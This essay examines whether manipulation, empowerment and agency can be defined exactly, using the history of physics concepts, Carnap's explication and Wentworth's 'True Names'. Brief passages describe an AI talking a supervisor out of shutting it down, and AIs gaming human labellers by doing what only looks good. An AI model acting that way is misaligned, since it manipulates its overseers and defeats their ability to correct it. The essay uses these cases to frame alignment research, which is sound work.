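# Turning everyday concepts of manipulation, empowerment and agency into exact definitions

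## The question, and what became of everyday physical concepts

Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining what people do by what they believe, want, intend and choose. For example, someone might say that a colleague left early because she wanted to catch a train and believed it departed at five. Its counterpart for objects is intuitive physics, also called folk physics, which consists of people's untaught expectations about how things move, fall, warm up and collide. People use it when they grab a cup before it slides off a tilting tray.

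Cognitive scientists class both folk psychology and intuitive mechanics as intuitive theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an intuitive theory as an informal and usually incomplete understanding of one domain, which people reach without instruction and which nearly always concerns causes. Each theory has an ontology, the things and properties that people using it assume exist. Folk psychology includes beliefs and desires, and intuitive mechanics includes bounded solid objects. The ontology can be wrong, and people do not readily give it up. Even professional astronomers take longer to verify a statement about orbits when the science conflicts with the intuition that everything circles the Earth.

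Scholars disagree about whether folk psychology is a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) distinguishes the capacity to predict and explain behaviour through mental states from the theory that may lie behind it. One popular view is that the brain stores psychological principles and reasons from them. A rival view is that people imagine themselves in the other person's place. Much of the evidence comes from the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A puppet called Maxi hides chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it to the refrigerator, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look. Children up to about four typically choose the refrigerator, where the chocolate is, while children over five typically choose the cupboard. The standard reading is that the younger children do not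 yet grasp that a belief can be false, though some researchers attribute their errors to the demands of the task. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that adults theorise much less than this implies. To predict that Betty will stop at a red light, John needs only the generalisation that most drivers stop, not an opinion about her beliefs. If people do hold a theory, it can be false, and Paul Churchland proposed in 1981 that folk psychology is radically false.

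Physicists began with everyday notions of heat, weight, force and "at the same time", and ended with exact quantities that match those notions only imperfectly. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, asks whether anyone can do the same for manipulation, empowerment and agency. Roughly, manipulation is a bad kind of influence on what a person believes or wants, empowerment is a gain in her ability to get what she wants, and agency is her own aims directing what she does. Byrnes guesses that these concepts have no useful exact form. He also grants that the comparison is uneven, since he thinks the faults of intuitive physics are far more minor than theirs.

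The question matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. Much of that work aims at AIs that help people get what they want, but an AI capable enough to do that can often change what they want as well. If a supervisor wants to shut an AI down, the AI could disable the off button, but it could also talk her out of wanting to press it. A measure that only checks whether people get what they want would not detect a problem in the second case. A designer who wants to rule out such persuasion but allow honest advice has to state the difference between them, and as far as Byrnes can tell, the field has not yet found a principled way to do that.

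### Heat and temperature

Take 100 g of water and 1 kg of water, both at 80 °C. A thermometer gives the same reading in each. Now let each cool to 0 °C against a block of ice. The 100 g melt about 100 g of ice, and the kilogram melts about 1 kg. The arithmetic is short. Water gives up about 4.19 joules per gram for every degree it cools, so 80 degrees yield about 335 joules per gram, and melting one gram of ice takes about 334. In symbols,

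Q = m c ΔT,

where Q is the heat given up, m the mass, c the heat per gram and degree (the specific heat) and ΔT the fall in temperature.

The two bodies of water are equally hot, but one has ten times as much heat to give. Pouring away half the water reduces the heat available without changing the temperature. The everyday word "heat" covers both quantities, so one speaker can defend saying that the kilogram "has more heat" and another can defend saying that it "has the same heat".

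In their 1983 chapter "When Heat and Temperature Were One", Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued that the first systematic users of thermometers, the Experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento, worked with a single concept of this kind. The Accademia was a scientific society in Florence, active from 1657 to 1667. Its Experimenters thought of a hot or cold source acting on a recipient with more or less strength, and they recorded what happened to the recipient. This way of thinking did not require them to ask separately how much heat had passed between the two. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature around 1760. An experiment of Fahrenheit's had pointed to different heating effects of water and mercury, and Black concluded that different substances need different amounts of heat to rise by one degree. He also recognised latent heat. Melting ice takes in heat while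 the reading of a thermometer standing in it does not change, so anyone with only one concept would have to say that the same quantity is both rising and constant.

People had managed without the distinction because, for one kettle of water, the rise in temperature is proportional to the heat supplied, so treating the two as one quantity causes no mistakes. It does cause mistakes when someone compares different amounts or substances, or watches something melt. In a letter to Carey about the chapter, John McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that he believed all concepts except mathematical ones were confused to some extent, so an intelligent program must be able to use confused concepts and amend them when it discovers the confusion. He was interested in how far one can go with such a concept and which symptoms reveal the confusion. For heat, the symptom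 is a case where two tests that normally agree give opposite answers. Someone who suspects that "empowerment" hides two quantities could look for a similar case, where a person gains power by one test and loses it by another.

The everyday concept of heat was separated into more than two quantities. After a cold night a metal railing and a wooden bench are at the same temperature, but the railing feels colder because metal carries heat away from the hand faster. Touch therefore responds partly to a rate of flow. Modern thermodynamics also distinguishes the energy a body contains from heat proper, which is energy passing from a hotter body to a colder one. Pupils who learn these distinctions still have the everyday concept, which was not simply nonsense. In *Is heat hot?*, a study of how adolescents learn the subject, Wiser and Amin (2001) reported success with teaching that integrated the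 everyday view with the scientific one. They connected that success with the trouble young adolescents have when a teacher presents the two views as equally valid alternatives. This suggests that a good replacement explains what people were noticing when they used the older concept.

Black also drew his distinction without a correct account of what heat is. Many prominent scientists of the late eighteenth century took heat to be a subtle fluid, caloric, and *Counting Caloric* points out that some of the key pioneers of thermodynamics were among them. Scientists have since abandoned the fluid but kept the quantities that these believers in it measured. A researcher might similarly find a usable measure of manipulation while holding a mistaken view of what free choice is, though the example shows only that this is possible.

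### How "how hot" became a number

Temperature is the part of the old concept closest to the everyday question of how hot something is. Physicists kept this everyday notion and corrected it. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells the story in his book *Inventing Temperature*. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, scientists first had to decide what could count as a fixed point and how to compare one instrument with another.

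A fixed point is something that always happens at the same temperature, so it can serve as a mark on a thermometer's scale. To check whether the boiling of water is a fixed point, one needs a reliable thermometer, which can't be made without fixed points. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes quote the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman graduated his thermometers by his own standard. Boiling also turned out to be less steady than people had assumed, since water in a very clean, smooth vessel can heat well past its usual boiling point before it boils.

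Chang calls the way out epistemic iteration. Investigators start from an existing system that they accept as good enough, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People trusted touch enough to recognise instruments whose readings rose near obviously hot things. Once they had accepted the instruments, they could overrule touch where the two disagreed. For example, a lukewarm basin feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) proposed an absolute scale on theoretical grounds, and experimenters corrected their practical thermometers towards it in steps. According to the NYU notes, Chang stresses that investigators need not accept the whole starting system, and that it does not determine where the inquiry will end.

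The modern definition came late in this process:

1/T = ∂S/∂E.

Here E is the body's energy and S its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit its large-scale description. T is high when adding a little energy makes relatively few new arrangements possible. Byrnes repeats the alignment researcher John Wentworth's observation that an observer who knew the velocity of every particle would not need temperature. So a concept can depend on leaving out detail and still be exact. This removes one possible objection to exact definitions of psychological concepts, that these concepts are useful only to observers who do not know everything about the brain.

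### Weight and mass

A heavy suitcase is hard to lift, and on a trolley it is hard to get moving. Everyday speech uses one word for both. In Newton's mechanics the difficulty of lifting comes from weight, the force with which gravity pulls on the suitcase, and the difficulty of getting it moving comes from mass, its resistance to acceleration:

W = m g and F = m a.

One kilogram weighs about 9.8 newtons on the Earth and about 1.6 on the Moon, but the push needed to give it a certain acceleration on a frictionless surface is the same in both places. Gravity hardly varies from one town to the next, so a trader can confuse weight with mass without losing money. The variation becomes noticeable over longer distances. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, and found that it lost about two and a half minutes a day. Newton later used the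 result as evidence that gravity is weaker there.

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, use such cases to list the ways a concept can change along with the theory around it. Scientists may divide one concept into two, as Black did, or merge two into one. They may also reanalyse an apparently simple property of a thing as a relation between things. The paper's example is Newton's treatment of weight, which split the everyday concept into mass and weight. A stone has the same mass everywhere, but it has weight only in relation to another body, and its weight in relation to the Earth differs from its weight in relation to the Moon.

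Children go through a related change on a small scale. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, younger children's concept of weight still centred on how heavy things feel, while children of eight or nine distinguished weight from density and saw weight as a fundamental property of matter. At the same time, children came to see materials as the basic constituents of objects. Dividing "agency" or "manipulation" into distinct concepts may well also force changes in related concepts, such as responsibility.

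### Simultaneity

In Einstein's 1905 theory, whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, while in everyday use they simply happen at the same time or they do not. Einstein asked how anyone would establish that two distant events are simultaneous, and gave a procedure that uses light.

Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, leaving a mark at each end on both the track and the train. An observer on the ground stands midway between the marks on the track, and the two flashes reach her together. Since the light travelled equal distances at the same speed, she concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger sits midway between the marks on the train. Seen from the ground, he is moving towards the light from the front and away from the light from the rear, so the front flash reaches him first. He is also equally far from his two marks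 and finds that light has the same speed in both directions, so he applies the same rule, just as correctly, and concludes that the front strike came first.

For observers in steady relative motion at speed v, the times are related by

Δt′ = γ (Δt − v Δx / c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where Δt and Δx are the separations in time and distance for one observer, Δt′ is the separation in time for the other, and c is the speed of light. Put two strikes about 300,000 km apart and make them simultaneous on the ground, so that Δt = 0. A traveller at six tenths of the speed of light, for whom γ is 1.25, finds them three quarters of a second apart. For a train at 30 metres per second and strikes a kilometre apart, the discrepancy is about a third of a trillionth of a second. No one was ever going to notice that on a railway journey.

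Physicists kept the concept of simultaneity but defined it relative to a frame of reference. Once the frame is specified, whether two events are simultaneous has an exact answer. Physicists also found that if a signal no faster than light could travel from one event to another, observers in every frame agree which came first, so causes precede their effects for everyone.

Manipulation might need a similar addition. Many people would explain it by comparing what a person ends up wanting with what she would have wanted otherwise, which requires a baseline, a comparison case without the influence in question. Baselines may be harder to work with than frames. The formula above converts one observer's answer about simultaneity into another's, and no frame is better than the rest. No such formula is known yet for baselines, and people think some baselines are better than others. For example, what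 a person would want if left alone with a pile of false leaflets is a poor standard for what she "really" wants.

### Impetus, and whether it became momentum

Aristotle held that a moving thing needs a mover, which made it hard to explain why a stone keeps flying after it has left the hand. He suggested that the air pushes it along. Medieval critics replaced the air with a cause inside the stone. In fourteenth-century Paris, Jean Buridan taught that the thrower gives the stone an impetus that keeps it moving, and that this impetus increases with the stone's speed and the amount of matter it contains. (Psychologists sometimes speak of an "Aristotelian impetus theory", which confuses Aristotle's theory with the medieval one that replaced it.) In Newton's mechanics, a body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. This makes impetus unnecessary, because steady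 motion needs no cause.

Historians have differed on whether physicists dropped impetus or refined it into momentum, which is mass times velocity. Pierre Duhem saw Buridan as a forerunner of the modern science of motion, with some reason, since Buridan's impetus grows with speed and quantity of matter, as momentum does, and he thought it would last if nothing resisted it. Anneliese Maier, who studied the scholastic texts after Duhem, stressed that impetus is what keeps the stone moving, while momentum is a measure of the stone's motion. Momentum is also relative to the observer, which an inner cause can hardly be. A ball on the lap of a passenger in a moving train has no momentum relative to the passenger but plenty relative to someone on the platform. Some defenders of impetus also allowed a circular kind that would carry a wheel or a planet round, but momentum has no circular kind, and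 a body moving freely travels in a straight line.

The disagreement depends on which part of the concept one counts as essential. If it is the measure, physicists kept impetus and corrected it, but if it is the explanation, they abandoned it. The second reading seems better, because defenders of impetus introduced it to explain why motion continues. The same choice will arise for a definition of manipulation that gets the amount of manipulation right in most cases but drops the idea that one person's will has displaced another's.

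### The curved-tube experiments

Physicists abandoned the concept of impetus, but some students still reasoned with something like it. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University tested 47 students for a 1980 paper in *Science*. According to *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report from that December, 15 had no formal physics education, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had finished at least one college course. The students saw diagrams of a ball moving along a curve and had to draw its path once nothing held it to the curve. The right answer was always a straight line. For a C-shaped tube, 33 per cent drew the ball still curving after it came out, and for a spiral tube, 51 per cent did. For a ball whirled on a string, 30 per cent thought it would keep curving after its release. In interviews, some of them explained that the tube or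 string gives the ball a curving "momentum", which then dies away.

The researchers took this as evidence of a shared theory close to the medieval one. The higher figure for the spiral fits that reading, since under such a theory a longer bend would give the object a stronger tendency to curve. Across a series of studies with this kind of task, an average of about 36 per cent of answers were curved. Among people who had not formally studied physics, the average was about 49 per cent.

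Other findings cast doubt on the theory. People accurately predicted the straight path when experimenters presented the spiral as a garden hose with water coming out of it. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985), adults also did better on the tube problem when they chose the natural path from moving displays instead of still pictures. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) gave the drawing task to children between 4 and 12 and to college students. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the students, and school-aged children did worse, which is not what one would expect if education gradually weakened an early theory. Cooke and Breedin (1994) found that people's drawings and explanations changed with how the problem was displayed and what form of answer it called for, and they saw little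 evidence that impetus theory played a significant role. Kim (1999) describes the resulting division between researchers who credit students with a general conception of motion and those who credit them with piecemeal knowledge. People may guess from remembered cases and mention "momentum" only when an interviewer asks them to justify the guess.

In five experiments on thrown balls, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half the participants believed a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand. Medieval physics does not explain this error, because a fading impetus should slow the ball down. Hecht and Bertamini propose that observers project their own intentions onto the ball, or even feel that they still have some power over it while it is close. This agrees with a broader claim in Rose's *Mentalizing Objects*, which disputes the usual assumption that folk psychology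 and folk physics work independently. In one study Rose reports, participants read about a mechanism in a plant that released too much toxin and killed the plant. They were much readier to call the mechanism the cause of death when the story described the release as intentional. If Rose is right, part of what physicists had to remove from everyday physics was folk psychology. That would make physics a less encouraging precedent than it seems, because an exact definition of agency has to keep the idea that physicists removed.

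### Intuitive physics as noisy simulation

If people are this bad at physics, it is odd that they so rarely drop the dishes. Since the early 2010s an influential group of researchers has argued that people run something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum gave the best-known version in 2013, with towers of blocks among its examples. To judge whether a tower will fall, the mind first turns what it sees into a rough model of the scene, with positions that are slightly uncertain. It then runs the model forward several times under approximately Newtonian rules, starting from slightly different positions each time. The judged chance of a fall is the share of runs in which the tower falls:

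P(fall) ≈ (number of runs that end in a fall) / (number of runs).

A tower that is only just stable will topple in many of the runs, and so will look unstable. The account therefore explains some errors by noise in the input, without assuming a false law of motion.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on intuitive physics, which covers work up to 2025, notes that the systematic mistakes reported in the older literature largely disappear when people see scenes in realistic motion, but that there is no strong consensus yet. One difficulty it cites is a 2020 result by Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, a physical version of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two outcomes together as likelier than one of them alone. A mind that simply counted simulated runs could not do this, because every run that contains both outcomes contains each. Defenders of simulation have answered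 that the mind simulates only part of a scene, which would produce errors where the simulation is incomplete. Several current accounts, including a 2025 paper by Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Tomer Ullman, combine simulation with shortcuts such as "if it's tall, it'll fall".

The simulation and impetus accounts may describe different abilities. Smith, Battaglia and Vul argue in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* that people's physical intuitions vary by task, rather than coming from a single system of knowledge that is sound on some physical principles and unsound on others. If they are right, catching a ball uses a different ability from explaining its path on paper, and people rely on impetus mainly when explaining.

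Folk psychology may have the same two layers, a practical skill and people's explanations of it. People could be fairly good at telling advice from manipulation in person, but very bad at explaining the difference. Refuting their explanations would then not show that they lack the skill. But a noisy simulation of falling blocks succeeds because it approximates real laws of motion. Nobody has yet shown that judgements of manipulation approximate anything comparable.

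### Vital force, and a distinction that disappeared

Vital force is a clearer example of a dropped concept than impetus, since nothing in modern science can plausibly be called its successor. Through the eighteenth century and much of the nineteenth, many physiologists and chemists believed that living matter contains a special force that ordinary matter lacks. The idea still had defenders in the 1890s, although textbooks often date its end to 1828, when Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without a kidney. In the 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of very young sea-urchin embryos and found that a single cell could grow into a complete small larva. He reasoned that no machine can do that when cut in half, so something other than mechanism must be at work. This was a serious argument at the time, and biologists answered it and others like it piecemeal,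 explaining fermentation by enzymes, inheritance by genes, and development by signals between cells. Eventually vital force was no longer needed to explain anything.

People still have the impression behind the concept. Byrnes uses the term "vitalistic force" for the everyday sense that animals, people and cartoon characters are inherently unpredictable, not just unpredictable to an onlooker who lacks information. He thinks people get this sense by treating their own surprise as a property of the thing that surprises them, much as they treat their boredom as a property of the lecture. He and more hopeful writers mainly disagree about whether the concepts of agency and manipulation rest on the same error.

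Physicists have also dropped distinctions between things without denying that the things exist. Aristotle separated natural motion, such as a stone's fall, from artificial motion, such as a throw. Galileo replaced the two with one concept of motion, which Smith and colleagues give as an example of merging. The same laws of motion now cover both. This may be the precedent most relevant to manipulation. People clearly change one another's beliefs and desires, but the distinction between doing so by counsel, which is the good kind of influence, and doing so by manipulation could disappear.

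### Four possible outcomes

When people try to make an everyday concept exact, they either keep it with corrections, split it, make it relative to something, or drop it. It helps to know beforehand what each outcome would look like for the psychological concepts.

To keep the concept of empowerment but correct it, someone would have to find a quantity that agrees with ordinary judgement in clear cases and is reliable enough to be trusted over it in doubtful ones, just as people came to trust thermometers over touch. Wentworth's "True Name", a formula that keeps working even under heavy optimisation, is a stricter standard. If the concept were split instead, the result would be two or more exact quantities that usually rise together but sometimes don't. For example, a person's options might multiply while somebody else decides which of them she will want.

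If manipulation turned out to be relative, the same conversation would count as manipulation against one baseline and as advice against another. A claim of manipulation that left out the baseline would be incomplete, just as a claim that two events are simultaneous is incomplete without a reference frame. If researchers had to drop the concept, they could still describe how deception, threats and addictive design work, but no common measure would cover them all. Anyone instructing an AI not to manipulate people would then have to list the forbidden practices or leave the decision to somebody's judgement.

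## Setting the requirements for a replacement definition

Researchers need criteria for telling a good replacement definition from a bad one, and people can agree on those criteria more easily before anyone has a favourite formula. The usual starting point is the logician Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which uses the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Philosophers now often discuss explication as a kind of conceptual engineering, which means deliberately trying to improve concepts rather than describe them.

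### Carnap's four criteria

Explication begins with an informal account of the old concept. In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap concedes that nobody can state this concept in exact terms, but asks whoever replaces it to make it as clear as possible with explanations and examples. This step fixes which use of the word is at issue. The *Methodology* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap gives the example of Alfred Tarski's exact definition of truth, which covers "true sentence" but not "true friend". Someone defining manipulation would likewise set aside the manipulation of levers and spreadsheets.

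The new concept then has to meet four criteria, each to a sufficient degree. It should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to a system of other concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap means it helps people formulate many general statements, such as empirical laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

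One of Carnap's examples replaces "warmer", as people judge it by sensation, with temperature. Pinder (2018) checks this example against each requirement on the list in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. In most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is higher. Thermometers supply precise rules for applying the new concept. Temperature appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the temperature T of a gas to its pressure P, volume V and amount n (R is a constant). Both the rules and the laws are simple.

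Carnap accepts that the match with sensation is imperfect. He points out that the everyday concept of fish plainly covered whales, but zoologists stopped counting them as fish because a narrower concept was more useful in biology. So an explication may depart from everyday usage even in a clear case if the benefit is large enough.

Exact definitions can also reveal that one word covers two concepts, as Carnap found with confirmation. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now likely, so the probability of H given E, P(H | E), exceeds some threshold. Or they may mean that E makes H likelier than before, so P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The result supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still probably wrong. Carl Hempel had found that several plausible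 principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this paradox to combining principles about likelihood with principles about support. He later admitted that he had confused the two himself in parts of the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*.

Carnap also held that an explication can be more or less useful for a purpose, but not correct or incorrect, and that several explications of one concept can coexist.

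### Strawson's objection

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, replied in 1963 that laying down rules for exact scientific concepts "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks that readers usually stop at these remarks and miss the argument, which is that philosophical puzzles arise from the ways people use everyday concepts, such as to plead in court, judge one another's characters and describe how things feel. For example, if the same water feels warm to one person and cold to another, someone might wonder whether it is really neither. Giving the temperature in degrees does not answer that question, which is about warmth. Strawson wanted a philosopher to find the faulty step in the puzzling reasoning and explain why it had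 seemed sound.

Carnap answered that many such puzzles come from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that nothing of value is lost if a puzzle disappears when someone restates it exactly. He also denied a sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages, because precision had developed gradually. Pinder finds that the replies so far do not defeat Strawson's full argument. A more modest defence is that explication need not replace the old concept in everyday use. A physicist who uses temperature at work can still ask over dinner whether the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Brun (2015) similarly describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, which leaves people free to keep the old ones for other purposes.

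In alignment, though, Strawson's complaint has a practical form that this defence does not answer. The designer wants an AI that does not manipulate its users in the sense in which they object to manipulation. If she trains it to keep some other quantity low, she has changed the subject, and the users suffer for it. Pinder, following Jonah Schupbach, distinguishes explications that aim at fruitfulness and keep as much similarity as that allows from those that aim at similarity and accept whatever fruitfulness that leaves. Physicists and zoologists could mostly put fruitfulness first without harm; nobody was worse off when whales stopped being classified as fish. A designer of AI probably has to put similarity first, at least for clear cases, because people would be worse off if a definition reclassified a confidence trick as advice.

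### Goodhart's law and True Names

Carnap's criteria don't cover cases where the thing being classified responds to the definition. A whale does not change its behaviour because of how we classify it, but an AI trained to score well on a measure will tend to find whatever raises the score. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) explains the danger with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was producing huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded it for total weight, and it produced things more like lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Weight may have been a fair guide to useful output before the planners rewarded it, but the reward gave the factory a reason to make products for which weight was a bad guide.

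The same can happen when people label an AI's actions good or bad and developers train the AI to earn good labels. The AI learns to do what looks good to the labellers, which is usually also good, but with enough optimisation it learns to do things that look good to them and aren't.

Wentworth argues that some measures need not fail like this. Suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks information through stray radio signals. They design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers some of the secret by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had instead ensured zero mutual information between the leak and the internal signals, no analysis of the leaked signal would have helped her.

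A small example shows the difference. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². Correlation is covariance divided by a measure of how much each quantity varies, and the covariance here is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] E[Y] = E[X³] − E[X] E[X²] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0,

where E means the average. The cubes of −1 and 1 cancel, so the correlation is zero. Yet an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and if she sees Y = 1 she can rule 0 out. Before the leak, her uncertainty about X was log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. After it, one time in three no uncertainty remains, and two times in three she has to choose between two equally likely values, which is an uncertainty of one bit. The mutual information is the reduction:

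I(X; Y) = 1.585 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship, and this relationship has none. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, and it is zero only if no value of Y changes the probabilities of X. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, I(X; g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y) for every function g. So if I(X; Y) is zero, the eavesdropper learns nothing about X, whatever function she applies to Y.

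Zero mutual information holds up under this pressure, so it qualifies as one of Wentworth's True Names. Zero correlation is just as exact but does not qualify, so meeting Carnap's requirement of exactness is not enough. Wentworth first wrote that a True Name must be "precise", but changed the word to "robust" after a reader objected.

Other readers attacked the example. One pointed out that the guarantee covers only the signals that the engineers considered. Let K be a secret bit, let the radio signal R be an independent coin toss, and let the device's electricity use W be 1 when K and R differ and 0 when they match. Neither R nor W alone carries any information about K, but together they reveal it completely:

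I(K; R) = I(K; W) = 0, but I(K; R, W) = 1 bit.

The remedy is to measure the information in everything the adversary can observe. A definition of manipulation could have the same gap if it were applied to one message at a time, because an AI might mislead someone through a series of individually harmless messages.

Another reader objected that no finite sample can show that mutual information is zero. If two unconnected coins both land heads, heads, tails in three tosses, an estimate from those tosses alone gives 0.918 bits, as in the example above, although the true value is zero.

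Wentworth replied that Goodhart failures concern generalisation, not approximation. Let u(x) be the true value of an option x, and let u′(x) be a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε. If x′ is the best option according to the proxy and x* is the one that is really best, then

u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

Maximising a measure that is never more than one point out on a hundred-point scale therefore gives a result at most two points below the best possible, however hard anyone maximises it. The nail factory went wrong because weight was a roughly accurate measure for ordinary nails but a wildly inaccurate one for lumps.

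This is a good answer to the complaint about perfection, but it depends heavily on the word "never". Engineers can bound a leak because they know how their device works and can shield it with enough lead. Nobody understands the human mind that well, so it would be much harder to bound a measure's error across everything an AI might say to a person.

Wentworth grants that people sometimes get robust results without a definition. Competition and reputation gave buyers decent nails long before economists had a good mathematical account of either. But people have also got markets and codes disastrously wrong, and without a definition they often could not tell which parts of a successful arrangement were essential.

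### Looking for "force" in 1665

Someone who proposes a True Name needs evidence that it is the right one. Wentworth's test is to prove, and confirm by experiment, that systems which satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a researcher in 1665 who wants to define force and starts from how hard a push or pull feels.

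She would first look at what goes with the feeling. Heavier objects take more force to push, and a stronger push makes a thing speed up faster. This suggests looking for exact versions of force, mass and acceleration together. (Wentworth says that people already more or less had mass by then. This somewhat overstates what they had, since Newton's *Principia*, which defines quantity of matter, appeared in 1687, but the illustration still works.) She might measure force by how far it stretches a spring. On its own, that choice is no better founded than counting nails. People came to trust it because force, mass and acceleration fit F = ma in one experiment after another. For mathematical concepts such as information, the justification is usually a proof, such as that of the data processing inequality.

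Wentworth adds that such relations also guide the search, since heat is much easier to define exactly once one has temperature. But they make the task bigger. In a dialogue he wrote for the same discussion, a philosopher mentions that Alice and Bob both want an apple, and an alignment researcher asks what "wanting" is. They try a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much someone prefers it. But the function has to apply to the outcomes as Alice pictures them, so they need an account of her model of the world, and then of how something in that model corresponds to an actual apple. One reader thought this pedantic, since a programmer could represent an apple as an object with an owner. That works in a program, where the programmer decides what counts as an apple, but Alice can be mistaken about whether there is an apple in the bowl.

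By this test, a definition of manipulation would have to relate to definitions of wanting, believing and influencing in ways that could have turned out false.

There may be no such relations to find. Byrnes argued in the same discussion that a lifetime of learning makes human preferences messy, so a specification of what an AI should do about them could well be messy too, including where it draws the line between advice and manipulation. Wentworth thought that things with simple definitions also look messy until someone finds the definition. For example, the value of a nail is complicated, but the mathematics of a market that produces good nails is clean. He said it would count against his view if many able people failed to find a clean definition despite strong incentives, but at the time he thought too few people had the skill for their failures to prove much.

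### Whether the search needs experiments

The search for exact accounts of agency and related concepts is part of a research programme called agent foundations. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that he can hardly imagine an experiment that would help him with this research. He models his work on the theory of computation. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on that subject probably did not depend on experiments, and Altair thinks researchers already have a lifetime's experience of agents and need to understand it better rather than gather more. He also writes that the AI models of the time did not display what he was trying to understand.

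One commenter on the post objected that people and existing AI models can both be studied now, so there is little reason to trust a theory about a future machine if it covers neither. The commenter suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalise, and that its fame comes from a biased sample, because people don't talk about the elegant mathematics that never found a use. Another commenter listed important ideas that began with reasoning, including Einstein's on simultaneity. The first commenter replied that scientists tested and corrected those ideas by experiment before relying on them.

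The disagreement is older than Altair's post. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) proposes deliberately producing things like deception in current models, under safe conditions, and learning to measure them. It argues that scientific theories have historically needed a large base of evidence. A reply to *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argues the other side, that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist.

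In June 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, attacked the compromise view that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. The writer argued that if there is an abstract theory of agency, meaning a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, experiments add nothing to it, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of computability. If there is no such theory, researchers should do their empirical work under another name. A reader replied that such a theory might be sound without experiments, but that it must describe present-day examples of the problem if it is to solve it. The writer agreed that this would be the most satisfying result, but thought it possible to understand some simpler, more powerful agents first, as chemists can make simple materials without being able to characterise every compound.

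*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, posted a few days later, addresses a more useful question, which is at what level of abstraction agency could be defined. It compares agency to computation. What a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) can compute is a matter of pure mathematics. Which computations are practical depends partly on facts about our universe, and what a particular chip does also depends on physics. One can ask how different the universe could be before a proposed definition stopped working.

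The either-or in the earlier post seems to me to need splitting, since it treats a theorem and its application as one thing.

The claim that a formula captures what people call manipulation is a claim about people, so it needs evidence, even though a theorem about the formula needs no experiment. In the radio example, the mathematics guarantees secrecy only after somebody has checked what the device actually emits.

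### Limits of conceptual engineering

Herman Cappelen, who supports conceptual engineering, raises another doubt, which applies to any attempt to improve a concept. He argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that people have little control over what words mean. Meanings depend on a word's history, on experts and on speakers' surroundings, in ways nobody fully knows, so announcing a better meaning for "manipulation" will not give the word that meaning. One answer is that a designer does not need to change English, because a formula in a training objective has its effect whatever the public means by the word. Cappelen's point still matters for labels, because customers who see an assistant advertised as one that "does not manipulate" will take the word in its ordinary sense.

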